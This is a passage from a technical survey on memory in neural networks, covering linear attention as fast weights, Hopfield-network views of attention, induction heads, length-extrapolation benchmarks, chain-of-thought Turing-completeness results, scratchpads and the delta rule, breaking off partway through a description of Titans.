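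$$\sum_{i \le t} v_i\,(k_i \cdot q_t) = \Big(\sum_{i \le t} v_i k_i^\top\Big)\, q_t = W_t\, q_t$$

Here $W_t$ is the fast weight matrix after $t$ tokens, and the trained matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ correspond to Schmidhuber's slow network.

A softmax does not allow this rearrangement, because each score sits inside an exponential. Linear transformers replace $e^{q \cdot k}$ with a product $\phi(q) \cdot \phi(k)$, where $\phi$ is a fixed function that keeps the entries positive, and then divide by the sum of the scores:

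$$\frac{\sum_i v_i\,\left(\phi(k_i) \cdot \phi(q_t)\right)}{\sum_j \phi(k_j) \cdot \phi(q_t)} = \frac{W_t\,\phi(q_t)}{z_t \cdot \phi(q_t)}, \qquad W_t = W_{t-1} + v_t\,\phi(k_t)^\top, \qquad z_t = z_{t-1} + \phi(k_t)$$

Such a model has to keep only $W_t$ and $z_t$, however long the text becomes. But Schlag and colleagues inferred from the fast weight view that its memory capacity is limited.

A softmax model can learn to focus on one slot by making its queries longer. The linear model in the earlier fast weight example cannot do this if $\phi$ leaves the vectors unchanged. That example stored 10, 20 and 30 under the keys (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). For the query (1, 0), whose matching key holds 10, the linear read returns 28/1.6 = 17.5 and the softmax read returns 18.4. With a query ten times as long, (10, 0), the linear read still returns 17.5 because the factor of ten cancels in the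 division, while the softmax read returns 10.4.

### The dispute over who came first

Schmidhuber argues that the transformer goes back to his group's work in Munich. In *Deep Learning*, a page first posted in 2019 and revised in February 2026, Schmidhuber (2019) includes the principles of transformers among the results that his group published in 1990 and 1991, and calls the fast weight model of 1991 an "Unnormalized Linear Transformer". Turing Post reports that after the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy posted about the history of attention, Schmidhuber responded that the term "attention" had first appeared in his 1992 paper on fast weights.

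Others accept the mathematical part of the claim. Raschka, in *About LayerNorm Variants in the Original Transformer Paper*, recommends the fast weight paper as an early approach that is fundamentally similar to modern transformers. In *Five Months in Munich*, a newsletter article written with some help from AI, akmaier responds to an essay that Schmidhuber published in June 2026 with a preface by David Ha of Sakana AI. Akmaier agrees that the linear attention mechanism already existed in the early 1990s and that later papers should say so, but credits Vaswani and colleagues with combining scaled dot products, several heads, position information, normalisation and a training method that suited the available hardware. Akmaier also repeats Schmidhuber's distinction between credit for inventing a method and credit for popularising it.

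The 2021 proof supports the claim that Schmidhuber's group had the linear special case of attention, including learned keys and values, in 1991. It does not support dating the transformer itself to 1991, because the group's model lacked the softmax, which changes what a read can return, and the stack of layers in which every token issues a query. There is also no direct evidence that the earlier work influenced the transformer. The transformer paper cites Schmidhuber twice, for the LSTM and for work on vanishing gradients, but not for fast weights. Most of the remaining disagreement is about how much credit an early discovery deserves when later researchers arrive at something similar by another route.

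### Attention as a Hopfield network

Graves and colleagues had already related the NTM's search by content to Hopfield's network of 1982, which recovers a stored pattern from a damaged copy. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, made the connection to attention precise. Their network stores patterns $x_1, \dots, x_N$ whose entries can be any real numbers. It holds a state $\xi$, to which they assign an energy:

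$$E(\xi) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log \sum_i e^{\beta\, x_i \cdot \xi} + \frac{1}{2}\,\xi \cdot \xi + \text{constant}$$

The first term is low when the state resembles a stored pattern, and the second keeps the state from growing without limit. The gradient of the energy is

$$\nabla E(\xi) = \xi - \sum_i p_i x_i, \qquad p = \text{softmax}(\beta\, x_1 \cdot \xi, \dots, \beta\, x_N \cdot \xi)$$

At a resting point the energy's gradient is zero, so the state $\xi$ equals the soft read it produces, $\sum_i p_i x_i$. The update rule replaces $\xi$ with this read. Ramsauer and colleagues proved that repeating the update brings the energy to a stationary value, and that a single update is nearly enough if the patterns are far apart. With the state as the query, the patterns as the keys and $\beta = 1/\sqrt{d_k}$, one update is one attention read in which the values equal the keys.

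A classical Hopfield network can store about $0.138d$ random patterns of $d$ entries with small errors, or about nine patterns for $d = 64$. The new network's capacity grows exponentially with $d$. For $d = 64$ and $\beta = 1$, Ramsauer and colleagues prove that it can store more than 1.6 million random patterns with a vector length of about 24, with 99.9% probability. This does not estimate an attention head's capacity, because real keys are not random and a transformer with 64-entry keys has a $\beta$ of 1/8. When several patterns are similar, the state settles on an average of them, as in an ordinary soft read. Ramsauer and colleagues found that transformer heads in the first layers mostly average over all the patterns, and that heads in higher layers average over smaller groups.

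The match is less complete for the values. To produce an output, Ramsauer and colleagues multiply the retrieved pattern by a further matrix $W_V$. If the rows of $Y$ are the original token vectors, the values are then

$$V = Y W_K W_V$$

A transformer's values are $V = YW_V$, while the Hopfield derivation by Ramsauer and colleagues gives $YW_KW_V$. They replace the product $W_KW_V$ with a single matrix to match the transformer, but this changes the model and does not follow from the energy. Without this replacement, a value can contain only information that is still in the key. If the key for "John moved to the hallway" keeps only John, the hallway cannot be recovered. The Hopfield result therefore explains how a head chooses its slots but not what it returns. *Modern Hopfield Networks with Continuous-Time Memories* (2025) restricts the match to a single head whose projection matrices leave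 the vectors unchanged.

Ramsauer and colleagues published their result three years after the transformer, so it explains attention but did not contribute to its design. They describe the transformer as an enhancement of End-to-End Memory Networks, which agrees with the comparison of parts.

### Finding a match and copying what came next

Trained transformers also contain a procedure similar to one the NTM learned for associative recall. The NTM searched its memory for the stored summary of the queried item, then shifted one slot forward to read the answer.

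The transformer version consists of two attention heads in different layers. The second is an induction head, and the survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) describes the pair as matching an earlier passage and copying what came after it. Suppose a text contains "the cat sat on the mat" and later "the cat". The model predicts "sat" as follows:

1. In an early layer, a head at each token reads the token just before it. The vector for "sat" now also records that "cat" came before.
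2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "cat" searches for a token that has "cat" recorded as its predecessor, and finds "sat".
3. The head copies "sat" towards the output, which raises its probability as the next word.

The NTM finds a matching slot and then shifts its head to the slot with the answer. In a transformer, the first layer attaches a label to each token's vector, so a later layer can search for the label and find the answer in the same slot, without a shift. This works only because the transformer recomputes its stored vectors. The NTM matched a summary of a whole item of three vectors, whereas the simplest induction head matches one token. The NTM also needed a separate write for each summary, while a transformer labels all its tokens at once.

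Gradient descent produced both procedures without anyone designing them, one in training on artificial lists and the other in training on ordinary text. The task therefore explains their similarity better than any influence of one model on the other does, since any system that continues a repeated sequence has to find the earlier occurrence and then take the next item.

Induction heads may explain much of in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a pattern from its input without any change to its weights. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argues that they play a major role even in large models, where they do more than copy repeated text. Because they rely on statistics within the text, they can continue sequences unlike any in the training data. The same paper concedes that the term "induction head" at first covered a loose cluster of behaviours, and much of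 the original evidence was that induction heads and in-context learning appeared together.

Removing the heads is a more direct test. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) set the output of every induction head to zero in three language models that had to predict artificial token sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights fell to chance. The model with 3 billion did much worse than before but stayed above chance, so it probably had another way to solve part of the task. Removing the same number of other heads had little or no effect.

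Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, trained a simplified transformer on a minimal in-context learning task and proved that its weights stay within a 19-dimensional space during training. In their experiments, three of these dimensions accounted for the appearance of an induction head. The time until the induction head appears grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context length makes it take about four times as long.

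## Which networks extrapolate to longer inputs, 2018 to 2026

Induction heads let a transformer continue a repeated passage, but a transformer has a fixed number of layers, and its heads cannot step along a list from the slot they last read. From 2018, several groups measured how much these limits matter by training transformers and networks with memory on short inputs and then testing them on longer ones.

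### One layer, used many times

A transformer with six layers applies six sequential steps to any input, whether the input has ten tokens or ten thousand. Some procedures need more steps as the input grows, so no fixed number of layers is enough for every length. In *Universal Transformers*, Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues (2018) replaced the stack of different layers with a single layer that the model applies repeatedly. In one version, the number of repetitions varies by token. The model adds a halting probability to a running total at each repetition and stops updating the token's vector once the total passes a threshold.

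The Universal Transformer is closely related to the Neural GPU, and Łukasz Kaiser worked on both. It becomes a Neural GPU if the attention step passes its input through unchanged, the feedforward step is a convolution, and the number of repetitions equals the length of the input.

Repeating a layer made a large difference on bAbI. The table shows the mean error of models trained on all 20 tasks together, with the number of failed tasks in brackets. The new results come from whichever of ten runs did best on validation data.

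| Model | 10,000 training questions per task | 1,000 training questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 22.1% (12) | 26.8% (14) |
| Universal Transformer | 0.47% (0) | 8.50% (8) |
| Universal Transformer with halting | 0.29% (0) | 7.78% (5) |
| Best earlier result | 2.9% (1), sparse DNC | 12.4% (11), End-to-End Memory Network |

The ordinary transformer overfitted at every size that Dehghani and colleagues tried. The model with halting used more repetitions when a question needed more supporting facts, averaging 2.3 for one fact, 3.1 for two and 3.8 for three. It had learned to vary its number of hops, whereas Sukhbaatar and colleagues had fixed the number in their model in advance.

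The length test was much harder. Dehghani and colleagues trained the models on strings of 40 decimal digits and tested them on strings of 400. Each cell shows the share of digits right, then the share of complete answers right:

| Model | Copy | Reverse | Add |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 45%, 9% | 66%, 11% | 8%, 0% |
| Transformer | 53%, 3% | 13%, 6% | 7%, 0% |
| Universal Transformer | 91%, 35% | 96%, 46% | 34%, 2% |
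| Neural GPU (with a curriculum) | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |

The transformer and the LSTM did no better on 400-digit addition than guessing, which would get about 10% of the digits right. The Universal Transformer did better than both on every task but still got nearly all the long sums wrong. The Neural GPU's perfect scores depended on a special training curriculum and on random test inputs, which rarely contain the long carries on which it fails.

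Later researchers often call these models looped transformers, and many have dropped the halting mechanism. *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026) cites evidence that on synthetic problems such as addition, a small stack of layers applied several times nearly matches an ordinary transformer of the same total depth.

### Fifteen tasks and the Chomsky hierarchy

Copying and addition are only two tasks, and a network might fail on them for reasons that have little to do with memory. A more systematic test needs tasks that theory has already sorted by the memory they require. The Chomsky hierarchy, which the linguist Noam Chomsky set out in 1956, provides such an order. It sorts formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow exact rules, by the simplest machine that can recognise them:

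| Class | Memory the machine needs | Example of a task |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | A fixed number of states | Decide whether a string has an even number of b's |
| Deterministic context-free | States and a stack | Reverse a string |
| Context-sensitive | States and a tape whose length depends on the input | Write a string twice |

At the top of the hierarchy are the languages that need a Turing machine with an unlimited tape.

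In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) trained 20,910 models on 15 tasks to find out whether neural networks follow the order of the hierarchy. Each task turns one string into another. The networks trained on strings of 1 to 40 symbols and were tested on strings of 41 to 500. The score is the share of output symbols that the network gets right, averaged over the test lengths, and 90% counts as solving the task. They reported the best result from ten random starting points, because they wanted to know whether a network could learn the right procedure at all.

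The stack network was a version of Joulin and Mikolov's, with eight numbers at each level instead of one. The tape network had a plain recurrent controller and mixed five actions at each step. It could write and then move left, move right or stay, or it could jump left or right by exactly the length of the input. It could not search by content. The transformer had five layers, and Delétang and colleagues tried it with five ways of encoding positions. This table shows how many tasks each network solved:

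| Network | Regular (4 tasks) | Deterministic context-free (4 tasks) | Context-sensitive (7 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain recurrent network | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| LSTM | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Stack network | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Tape network | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Transformer | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The recurrent networks follow the hierarchy well. More flexible memory allowed them to solve harder classes of task, and the LSTM's one success outside the regular class was a sorting task that requires only counting. The transformer does not fit the order at all, as some of the individual scores show:

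| Task | LSTM | Stack network | Tape network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even or odd number of b's | 100 | 100 | 100 | 52.0 |
| Reverse a string | 60.9 | 100 | 100 | 62.3 |
| Write a string twice | 57.6 | 52.8 | 100 | 52.8 |
| Add two binary numbers | 55.5 | 52.7 | 100 | 54.3 |
| Multiply two binary numbers | 53.1 | 52.7 | 58.5 | 52.2 |
| Sort symbols from an alphabet of five | 99.3 | 78.1 | 70.7 | 91.9 |

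Guessing scores 20% on sorting and 50% on the other tasks. Every network failed at multiplication, probably because the usual methods need more steps per symbol than these networks had.

Delétang and colleagues suspected that position encodings caused the transformer's poor performance on longer strings, because those strings contain position values that never appeared in training. On the string reversal task, the first layer's activations at length 50 were similar to those at length 40, but at length 150 they were completely different. More data and longer training did not help. The transformer did best on tasks where order matters little, such as sorting.

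Two features of the study favour the tape network. Its head can jump by the length of the input, which takes it straight back to the start of a string, whereas the Neural Turing Machine had to learn to search for the start. The study also judges networks by their best run, which hides how often training failed. The tape network averaged 74.3% on addition over its runs. Of the seven tasks beyond the regular class that it solved in its best runs, it averaged at least 90% on only two, reversing a string and writing it twice.

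The range of training lengths also mattered. The stack network failed to learn reversal when the training strings had fewer than ten symbols, probably because it could memorise such a small set.

Having a memory does not guarantee that a network will extrapolate. In *Modular Neural Computer*, Leon (2026) reports that a Differentiable Neural Computer learned to find the smallest number in a short array but did not find it reliably in much longer ones. Leon then set the weights of a network with external memory by hand, so that it carries out the algorithm exactly.

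### A Neural Turing Machine that runs in parallel

The tape network takes its steps one after another, like the models of 2014. The Parallelizable Neural Turing Machine (P-NTM) of Faria and Candido Junior, from February 2026, removes this restriction. Its heads take their instructions from the current input $x_t$ alone, not from what they have just read:

$$s^r_t = \text{softmax}(W_r x_t), \qquad s^w_t = \text{softmax}(W_w x_t), \qquad u_t = W_u x_t$$

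Here $s^r_t$ and $s^w_t$ are the shift weights of a read head and a write head, each covering one slot back, no move and one slot forward, and $u_t$ is the vector to write. The P-NTM has no search by content, no gate, no sharpening, no separate erase vector and no hidden state in its controller. All heads start at the first slot. A write replaces part of the old contents in proportion to the head's weight $w$ on the slot:

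$$M_t(i) = \left(1 - w_{t-1}(i)\right) M_{t-1}(i) + w_{t-1}(i)\, g(u_t)$$

where $g$ is a fixed function that keeps the stored numbers positive.

Each number in the memory therefore follows a rule of the form $v \to \alpha v + \beta$, and the model can work out every $\alpha$ and $\beta$ before it starts writing. Two such steps in a row make another step of the same form:

$$\alpha_2(\alpha_1 v + \beta_1) + \beta_2 = (\alpha_2 \alpha_1)\, v + (\alpha_2 \beta_1 + \beta_2)$$

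A computer can combine neighbouring steps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. This method, called a parallel scan, also produces all the intermediate results. With enough processors, 65,536 steps take about 16 rounds.

The positions of the heads work in a similar way. If a head moves forward one slot with weight 0.9 and stays put with weight 0.1, two such shifts put 0.81 of the weight two slots ahead, 0.18 one slot ahead and 0.01 on the starting slot. Shifts can be combined in any grouping, so a scan can compute the head's weights at every step. Faria and Candido Junior use a Fourier transform to turn the combination into multiplication. They then use logarithms to replace the product with a running sum, because a long product of small numbers would shrink to zero.

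The example also shows the blurring that sharpening was meant to prevent. A head that moves forward with a weight of 0.995 at each step has only 61% of its weight in the right place after 100 steps. At test time, the P-NTM therefore sets every shift weight below 0.01 to zero and rescales the others, so a nearly exact move becomes exact.

Without a hidden state, the model keeps track of its progress in its own output. In the parity task, for example, it writes the running result after every symbol, and that result becomes the next input. Faria and Candido Junior also put a minGRU layer, a simplified GRU that can run in parallel, in front of the memory to summarise earlier tokens.

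They adapted six tasks from Delétang and colleagues and added written intermediate steps where the answer needs them. Training used inputs of 1 to 40 symbols and testing used 41 to 120. An answer counted only if every symbol was right. The table shows the share of test answers that each model got right in the best of its ten runs:

| Task | LSTM | minGRU | Best transformer | NTM | P-NTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
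| Parity | 9% | 7% | 27% | 100% | 100% |
| Moves on a five-step cycle | 4% | 4% | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| Reverse | 14% | 9% | 21% | 100% | 100% |
| Write twice | 9% | 9% | 65% | 100% | 100% |
| Arithmetic modulo 5 | 6% | 8% | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Binary addition | 12% | 10% | 22% | 100% | 100% |

A network that made no errors up to length 48 and then failed completely would score 10%, so the recurrent networks without memory barely extrapolated beyond their training lengths.

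Success still depended on chance, and only 35% of NTM runs and 55% of P-NTM runs were perfect at every test length. The P-NTM's mean accuracy was slightly lower (93%, against 97% for the NTM) because accuracy in its bad runs often fell to zero somewhere between lengths 70 and 120, while accuracy in the NTM's bad runs declined gradually.

In the speed test, the P-NTM was 3.6 to 18.5 times as fast as the NTM, and the gain increased with sequence length. On sequences of 65,536 vectors, the NTM took 5.2 seconds, while the P-NTM took 4.0 seconds step by step and 0.28 seconds in parallel. Most of the gain therefore comes from the parallel scan rather than the simpler design. The scan needs the whole sequence in advance, as in training, so the model still generates answers one token at a time. The scan also keeps a copy of the memory for every step, so very long sequences may have to be split up.

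### Which parts of the Neural Turing Machine were needed

The P-NTM shows that a network can do these tasks without content-based addressing, and the tape network of 2022 suggests the same. The Baby-NTM of 2019, which preceded both, also kept only movement by position. The P-NTM does not directly test Graves, Wayne and Danihelka's claim that location-based addressing is essential for some kinds of generalisation, because it removes only content-based addressing.

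The original NTM used search to return to the start of a list. Separate read and write heads make this unnecessary, because the read head can stay at the first slot while the write head moves along. In one P-NTM that Faria and Candido Junior examined on parity, a write head stored the input in consecutive slots, and a read head later read them in order.

However, none of the six tasks requires the network to find an item by its content. Associative recall does, and a head that can move only one slot at a time would have to pass through every slot on the way to the answer. Shifting the head seems to be enough for going through data in order, but this doesn't show that content search was useless in the NTM.

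The evidence about the recurrent controller is less clear. The P-NTM's memory has no recurrent controller, but the minGRU layer in front of it is recurrent, and the training data include the intermediate results. Faria and Candido Junior expect the P-NTM to perform poorly when those steps are missing or unreliable, whereas an NTM can in principle keep track of them in its controller.

### Position encodings in transformers

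The best transformer's results in that comparison depended heavily on how it encoded positions. ALiBi lowers each attention score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens, while FIRE learns a function of that distance. Rotary encoding (RoPE), which many large open models use, rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position.

| Task | No encoding | RoPE | ALiBi | FIRE |
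|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 16% | 6% | 27% | 23% |
| Moves on a cycle | 19% | 7% | 56% | 44% |
| Reverse | 18% | 5% | 21% | 19% |
| Write twice | 24% | 5% | 65% | 28% |
| Arithmetic modulo 5 | 19% | 4% | 38% | 42% |
| Binary addition | 22% | 6% | 20% | 19% |

RoPE did worse than no position encoding on every task. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) also mentions evidence that RoPE may impair length generalisation, because in practice it behaves like a look-back over a fixed distance.

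Another approach, position coupling, gives the same position number to tokens that belong together, such as the units digits of two numbers and of their sum. According to *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025), this has brought major gains on arithmetic and logic tasks. But the designer has to know which tokens belong together, so the position numbers encode part of the algorithm, as the rows and pointers did in the Neural Programmer-Interpreter.

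In the broadest recent test, *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained transformers of three sizes with nine position encodings on inputs of size 8 to 32 and tested them on sizes up to 256. They used five random initializations for each combination, rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0%, and required more than 90% at every test size. Six of the 16 tasks met this threshold, including deciding which of two symbols is more common, checking nested brackets of one type, and a single look-up by content like the one an induction head performs. The failures included parity, binary addition, chains of two or three look-ups, and questions about whether two points in a graph are connected.

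Different tasks needed different position encodings, so results with one encoding do not establish what a transformer can learn. On parity, the transformers could not fit even their training data. Because this failure is not specific to longer inputs, a better position encoding alone is unlikely to fix it.

### Why looped transformers eventually fail

Looped transformers can take more steps on longer inputs, which should help with chains of look-ups. A 2026 review, *Loop the Loopies!*, describes strong length generalisation when the number of loops grows with the input, but notes that repeating the same update can stop helping far beyond the trained depth.

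Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) examined how this happens in *Beyond the Training Horizon*. Their main task resembles the Underground route task given to the Differentiable Neural Computer. The model receives a starting point and a list of relations, follows them one by one through a table of facts, and gives the final point. It has three layers, which it applies repeatedly, and no position encoding. They trained it on inputs of up to 12 tokens and supplied only the final answers.

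MR-Loop runs one loop per input token. A fixed position holds the current point, and attention moves one relation further along at each loop. This pattern continued beyond the training length. On 15-token inputs, Liang and colleagues could read every correct intermediate point from the model's activity, and on 20-token inputs, step 14 was right 93.8% of the time. On 30-token inputs, accuracy over steps 12 to 19 fell to 5.5%, but it rose to 83.6% when they replaced the state that held the current point with the matching state from a 20-token run. The model could still apply the next relation, but the longer input had damaged the state it started from.

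Nothing in the model repairs such damage. If each step goes wrong with probability $h$ and the model never recovers, the chance that $K$ steps are all correct is

$$(1 - h)^K$$

With an error rate of 1% per step, the chance of getting every step right is 89% for 12 steps, 74% for 30 and 37% for 100. If errors become more common with length, as they did here, accuracy falls faster. Sun and colleagues solved the same problem in their fractional stack in 1993 by rounding. The P-NTM's cut-off for small shift weights works in a similar way.

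Liang and colleagues also found that a model can pass a length test without following the intended steps. In another task, the model starts with a number, repeatedly multiplies it by the next input and adds 1, and keeps only the remainder after division by $M$. MR-Loop extrapolated for all five composite values of $M$ they tried, but for only one of the three primes. With $M = 50$, multiplying 3 or 8 by 10 and adding 1 gives the same remainder, 31, so later results don't depend on which of the two came before, and the model can ignore some of the earlier steps. Consistent with this, the intermediate results were hard to find in the model's activity for $M = 50$, although its answers were right. When $M$ is prime, different remainders stay different unless the input is a multiple of $M$.

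### Are these just toy tasks?

One partly valid objection to these studies is that networks with stacks and tapes were bound to win, because reversing a string suits a stack and writing it twice suits a tape. The tape network can jump by the length of the input, which almost solves the copying task, and transformers did better than it on sorting, where a tape helps little.

The parity result is harder to dismiss than results on the other tasks, because parity needs no external memory. A plain recurrent network solves it at every length tested, while transformers stay close to guessing. The result therefore reflects a real difference in what the networks learn easily. Artificial tasks also have the advantage that the correct answer is known at any length and cannot appear in the training data by accident.

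Small transformers trained from scratch might be a poor guide to large ones, so Altabaa and colleagues also gave 17 of their tasks to five pretrained language models. The models got a description and three solved examples of each task, with written reasoning switched off. At size 128, no model succeeded on any task except detecting whether a symbol occurs and finding whether two points in a graph are directly connected. They failed even at majority and the single look-up, which small transformers had learned, so size and general training do not remove the problem.

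Extrapolating on strings does not necessarily make a network better at language, but repeating a layer did improve language results. The Universal Transformer scored 28.9 BLEU on English-to-German translation, against 28.0 for an ordinary transformer of the same size, although halting slightly lowered its score. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage from several sentences of context, it reached a perplexity of 142 with halting, against 7,321 for the ordinary transformer. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) also attributes much of the gain from such models on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, to the repeated layer. Writable memory has no comparable record, and the NTM and DNC brought no clear benefit in Collier and Beel's translation tests.

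All of these limits apply to a transformer that must answer without writing intermediate steps. In theory, a transformer that can write enough of them and read them back can carry out any computation.

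## Written steps and writable memory in language models, 2019 to 2026

A language model that produces text one token at a time can read everything it has already written, so its output works like a tape that it can extend but not erase. From 2019, theorists worked out what a transformer could compute with such a tape, and from 2021 researchers trained language models to write intermediate steps on it. Other groups gave language models a memory of vectors or weights that the model can change while it reads.

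### A Turing machine in a list of moves

A Turing machine's tape can grow without limit, but a transformer's vectors have a fixed size. Siegelmann and Sontag had packed the tape into the digits of two numbers. In 2019 Jorge Pérez, Javier Marinković and Pablo Barceló proved, in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures*, that a transformer can simulate a Turing machine without storing the tape. It outputs a record of each step the machine takes and works out the contents of any cell from the earlier records.

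Suppose a machine starts at cell 0 of a blank tape:

| Step | Cell | Symbol it reads | Source of that symbol | Symbol it writes | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Blank | No earlier record | 1 | Right |
| 2 | 1 | Blank | No earlier record | 0 | Right |
| 3 | 2 | Blank | No earlier record | 1 | Left |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | Step 2 | 1 | Left |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | Step 1 | 0 | Right |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | Step 4 | 0 | Right |

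To find the current cell, the transformer adds up the moves so far, which attention can do by averaging over all the records. A second attention step then finds the latest record for that cell and copies its symbol. At step 6 there are two records for cell 1, from steps 2 and 4, and the transformer uses the one from step 4. This has the same effect as overwriting the cell, although both records remain. An NTM would change the memory slot itself.

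Pérez and colleagues' construction needs one encoder layer and three decoder layers. For a machine with 10 states and 4 symbols, each vector has 47 numbers. But the proof assumes that attention puts all its weight on the best match. It also assumes unlimited precision, because the position encodings must stay distinct however long the computation runs.

With fixed precision there are only finitely many position codes, so the proof fails. Attention without distinct positions depends only on the proportions of the symbols in the input. The strings ab and abab have the same proportions, so such a transformer cannot tell whether the number of a's is odd or even (parity). It can tell whether there are more a's than b's (majority). Altabaa and colleagues found that trained transformers likewise learned majority but not parity.

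Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, brought the proof closer to real language models. Their transformer has only a decoder, its records are ordinary tokens from a finite vocabulary, and it needs no position encodings. The main difficulty was that attention returns averages. If the head is at cell 3, the average move is 3/10 after ten records and 3/20 after twenty, so a search for the same cell would fail. They solved this with layer normalisation, which every transformer already has:

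$$\phi(x, y) = \text{LayerNorm}(x, y, -x, -y) = \frac{(x, y, -x, -y)}{\sqrt{2(x^2 + y^2)}}$$

With $x = 3/10$ and $y = 1/10$, the result is (0.67, 0.22, −0.67, −0.22). Using $x = 3/20$ and $y = 1/20$ gives exactly the same vector. The dot product of two such vectors is 1 only if the cells are the same.

Some idealisations remain. The precision must grow with the logarithm of the number of steps, attention must divide its weight evenly among the best matches, a token may read earlier tokens but not itself, and layer normalisation must be able to act on a chosen part of a vector. Under these conditions, the number of written steps determines what the transformer can compute:

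| Written steps for an input of $n$ tokens | What the transformer can do |
|---|---|
| None | Some regular languages are out of reach, if a standard conjecture holds |
| About $\log n$ | Little more, and no known practical problem benefits |
| Proportional to $n$ | Recognise every regular language, but nothing beyond the context-sensitive ones |
| Proportional to $n^2$ | Decide whether a path connects two points in a directed graph |
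| Any polynomial in $n$ | Solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine solves in polynomial time |

Like Siegelmann and Sontag's theorem, this one does not show that training would produce the required weights. Merrill and Sabharwal noted that a polynomial number of passes through a large model probably takes too much computation to be practical.

A later proof, in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025), removed the need for growing precision. It shows that a transformer with fixed weights and fixed precision can simulate any Turing machine if its context window, the text it can read at once, grows with the number of tape cells the computation uses. This saves space but takes more time, because the number of tokens for each machine step grows at least in proportion to the number of cells, according to *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (2025).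 A computation with 1,000 cells and a million steps would then take on the order of a billion tokens. A real model has a fixed window, so strictly speaking it is not Turing complete, just as no physical computer is.

### Scratchpads for addition and for Python

Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, trained language models to write intermediate steps before an answer, in what they called a scratchpad. For 29 + 57, the model first copies the sum with a carry of 0. On the next line it writes the digits still to add (2 and 5), the result so far (6) and the carry (1). The line after that has no digits left to add, a result of 86 and a carry of 0. Each line contains everything needed to write the next. The Neural Programmer-Interpreter kept the same information on its scratch pad but changed it in place, whereas a language model writes a new copy each time.

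"Show Your Work" (Nye et al., 2021) trained models with 2 million to 1 billion weights on sums of one to eight digits and also tested them on nine and ten digits. Without a scratchpad for intermediate steps, even the largest model failed to learn addition. With one, models above a certain size learned it, and accuracy on the longer sums rose with model size. Training a model on scratchpads first and then asking for direct answers brought no significant benefit, so the gain came mostly from writing the steps while answering, and much less from the extra information in the training data.

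The test covers an increase of only two digits, far less than the Neural Programmer-Interpreter's jump from 20 to 3,000, but scratchpads needed no new architecture. Written steps also limit the build-up of small errors, which Nye and colleagues saw as a weakness of recurrent models like the NTM, because the model has to choose a definite token at each step.

The second experiment took up the task that Zaremba and Sutskever had set in 2014, predicting what a program prints. A model with about 137 billion weights learned to write out a trace, giving each line of Python in the order it runs and the values of all variables after it. On simple artificial programs, this raised the share of correct answers from 20% to 41.5%. The results on short programs that people had written depended on the training data:

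| Training data | Direct answer | With a written trace |
|---|---|---|
| 374 programming problems | 10.3% | 5.1% |
| The same problems with about 17,000 programs that the model had written | 5.1% | 17.3% |
| The same again, with traces of programs from coding contests and millions of one-line examples | | 26.6% |

With little data, traces made the results worse. But unlike the traces for the Neural Programmer-Interpreter, these were easy to make, because the Python interpreter produced one for any program that ran, even if the program was wrong. The results leave out 288 of the 500 test problems because their traces did not fit in the 512 tokens the model could write.

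Nye and colleagues proposed using reinforcement learning next, so that a model could learn to use a scratchpad without examples of the right steps. This is now a standard part of training. Language models in 2026 write long series of steps, now called chains of thought, and training rewards the ones that lead to right answers. Recent models also solve many more problems than earlier ones without writing any steps.

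For exact calculation, a model in 2026 can also write a program, run it and read the result. The interpreter adds numbers of any length without error, so the model no longer has to carry digits itself. Zaremba and Sutskever had turned to reinforcement learning with this kind of tool use in mind, but a language model can learn much of it from examples, since a call to a tool is more text to predict. A running program also has variables that it can overwrite and look up by name, which the text lacks.

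### From fast weights to the delta rule

When a transformer uses text as memory, storage and computation grow with the length of the text, because each layer keeps a key and a value for every token so far and compares each new token's query with all the keys. The alternative is a memory of fixed size that the model updates as it reads, like the fast weights of the 1990s, in which stored items could interfere with each other.

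The delta rule, which goes back to Widrow and Hoff, reduces this interference by storing only the difference between the new value and what the memory already returns for its key:

$$W_t = W_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - W_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^\top$$

In the earlier example, the memory holds 10 under the key (1, 0) and 20 under (0, 1), so its weights are (10, 20). The memory already returns 22 for the key (0.6, 0.8), so storing 30 there with $\beta = 1$ adds 8 × (0.6, 0.8) and the weights become (14.8, 26.4). The new key then returns exactly 30. The old key (1, 0) returns 14.8 instead of 10, whereas plain addition would make it return 28.

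The rule can also overwrite a stored value. Storing 50 under (1, 0) in the original memory changes the weights to (50, 20), so the key then returns 50, whereas plain addition would make it return 60.

### Titans

Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, which first appeared in December 2024, replaced the matrix $W$ with a small neural network of one or more layers. The network's weights are the memory, and they keep changing after training, while the model reads new text. For each token $x_t$, the memory works as follows:

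1. Three trained matrices turn the token into a query, a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$, as in a transformer.
2. To read, the model feeds the query into the memory network $M$ and takes the output. The weights do not change.
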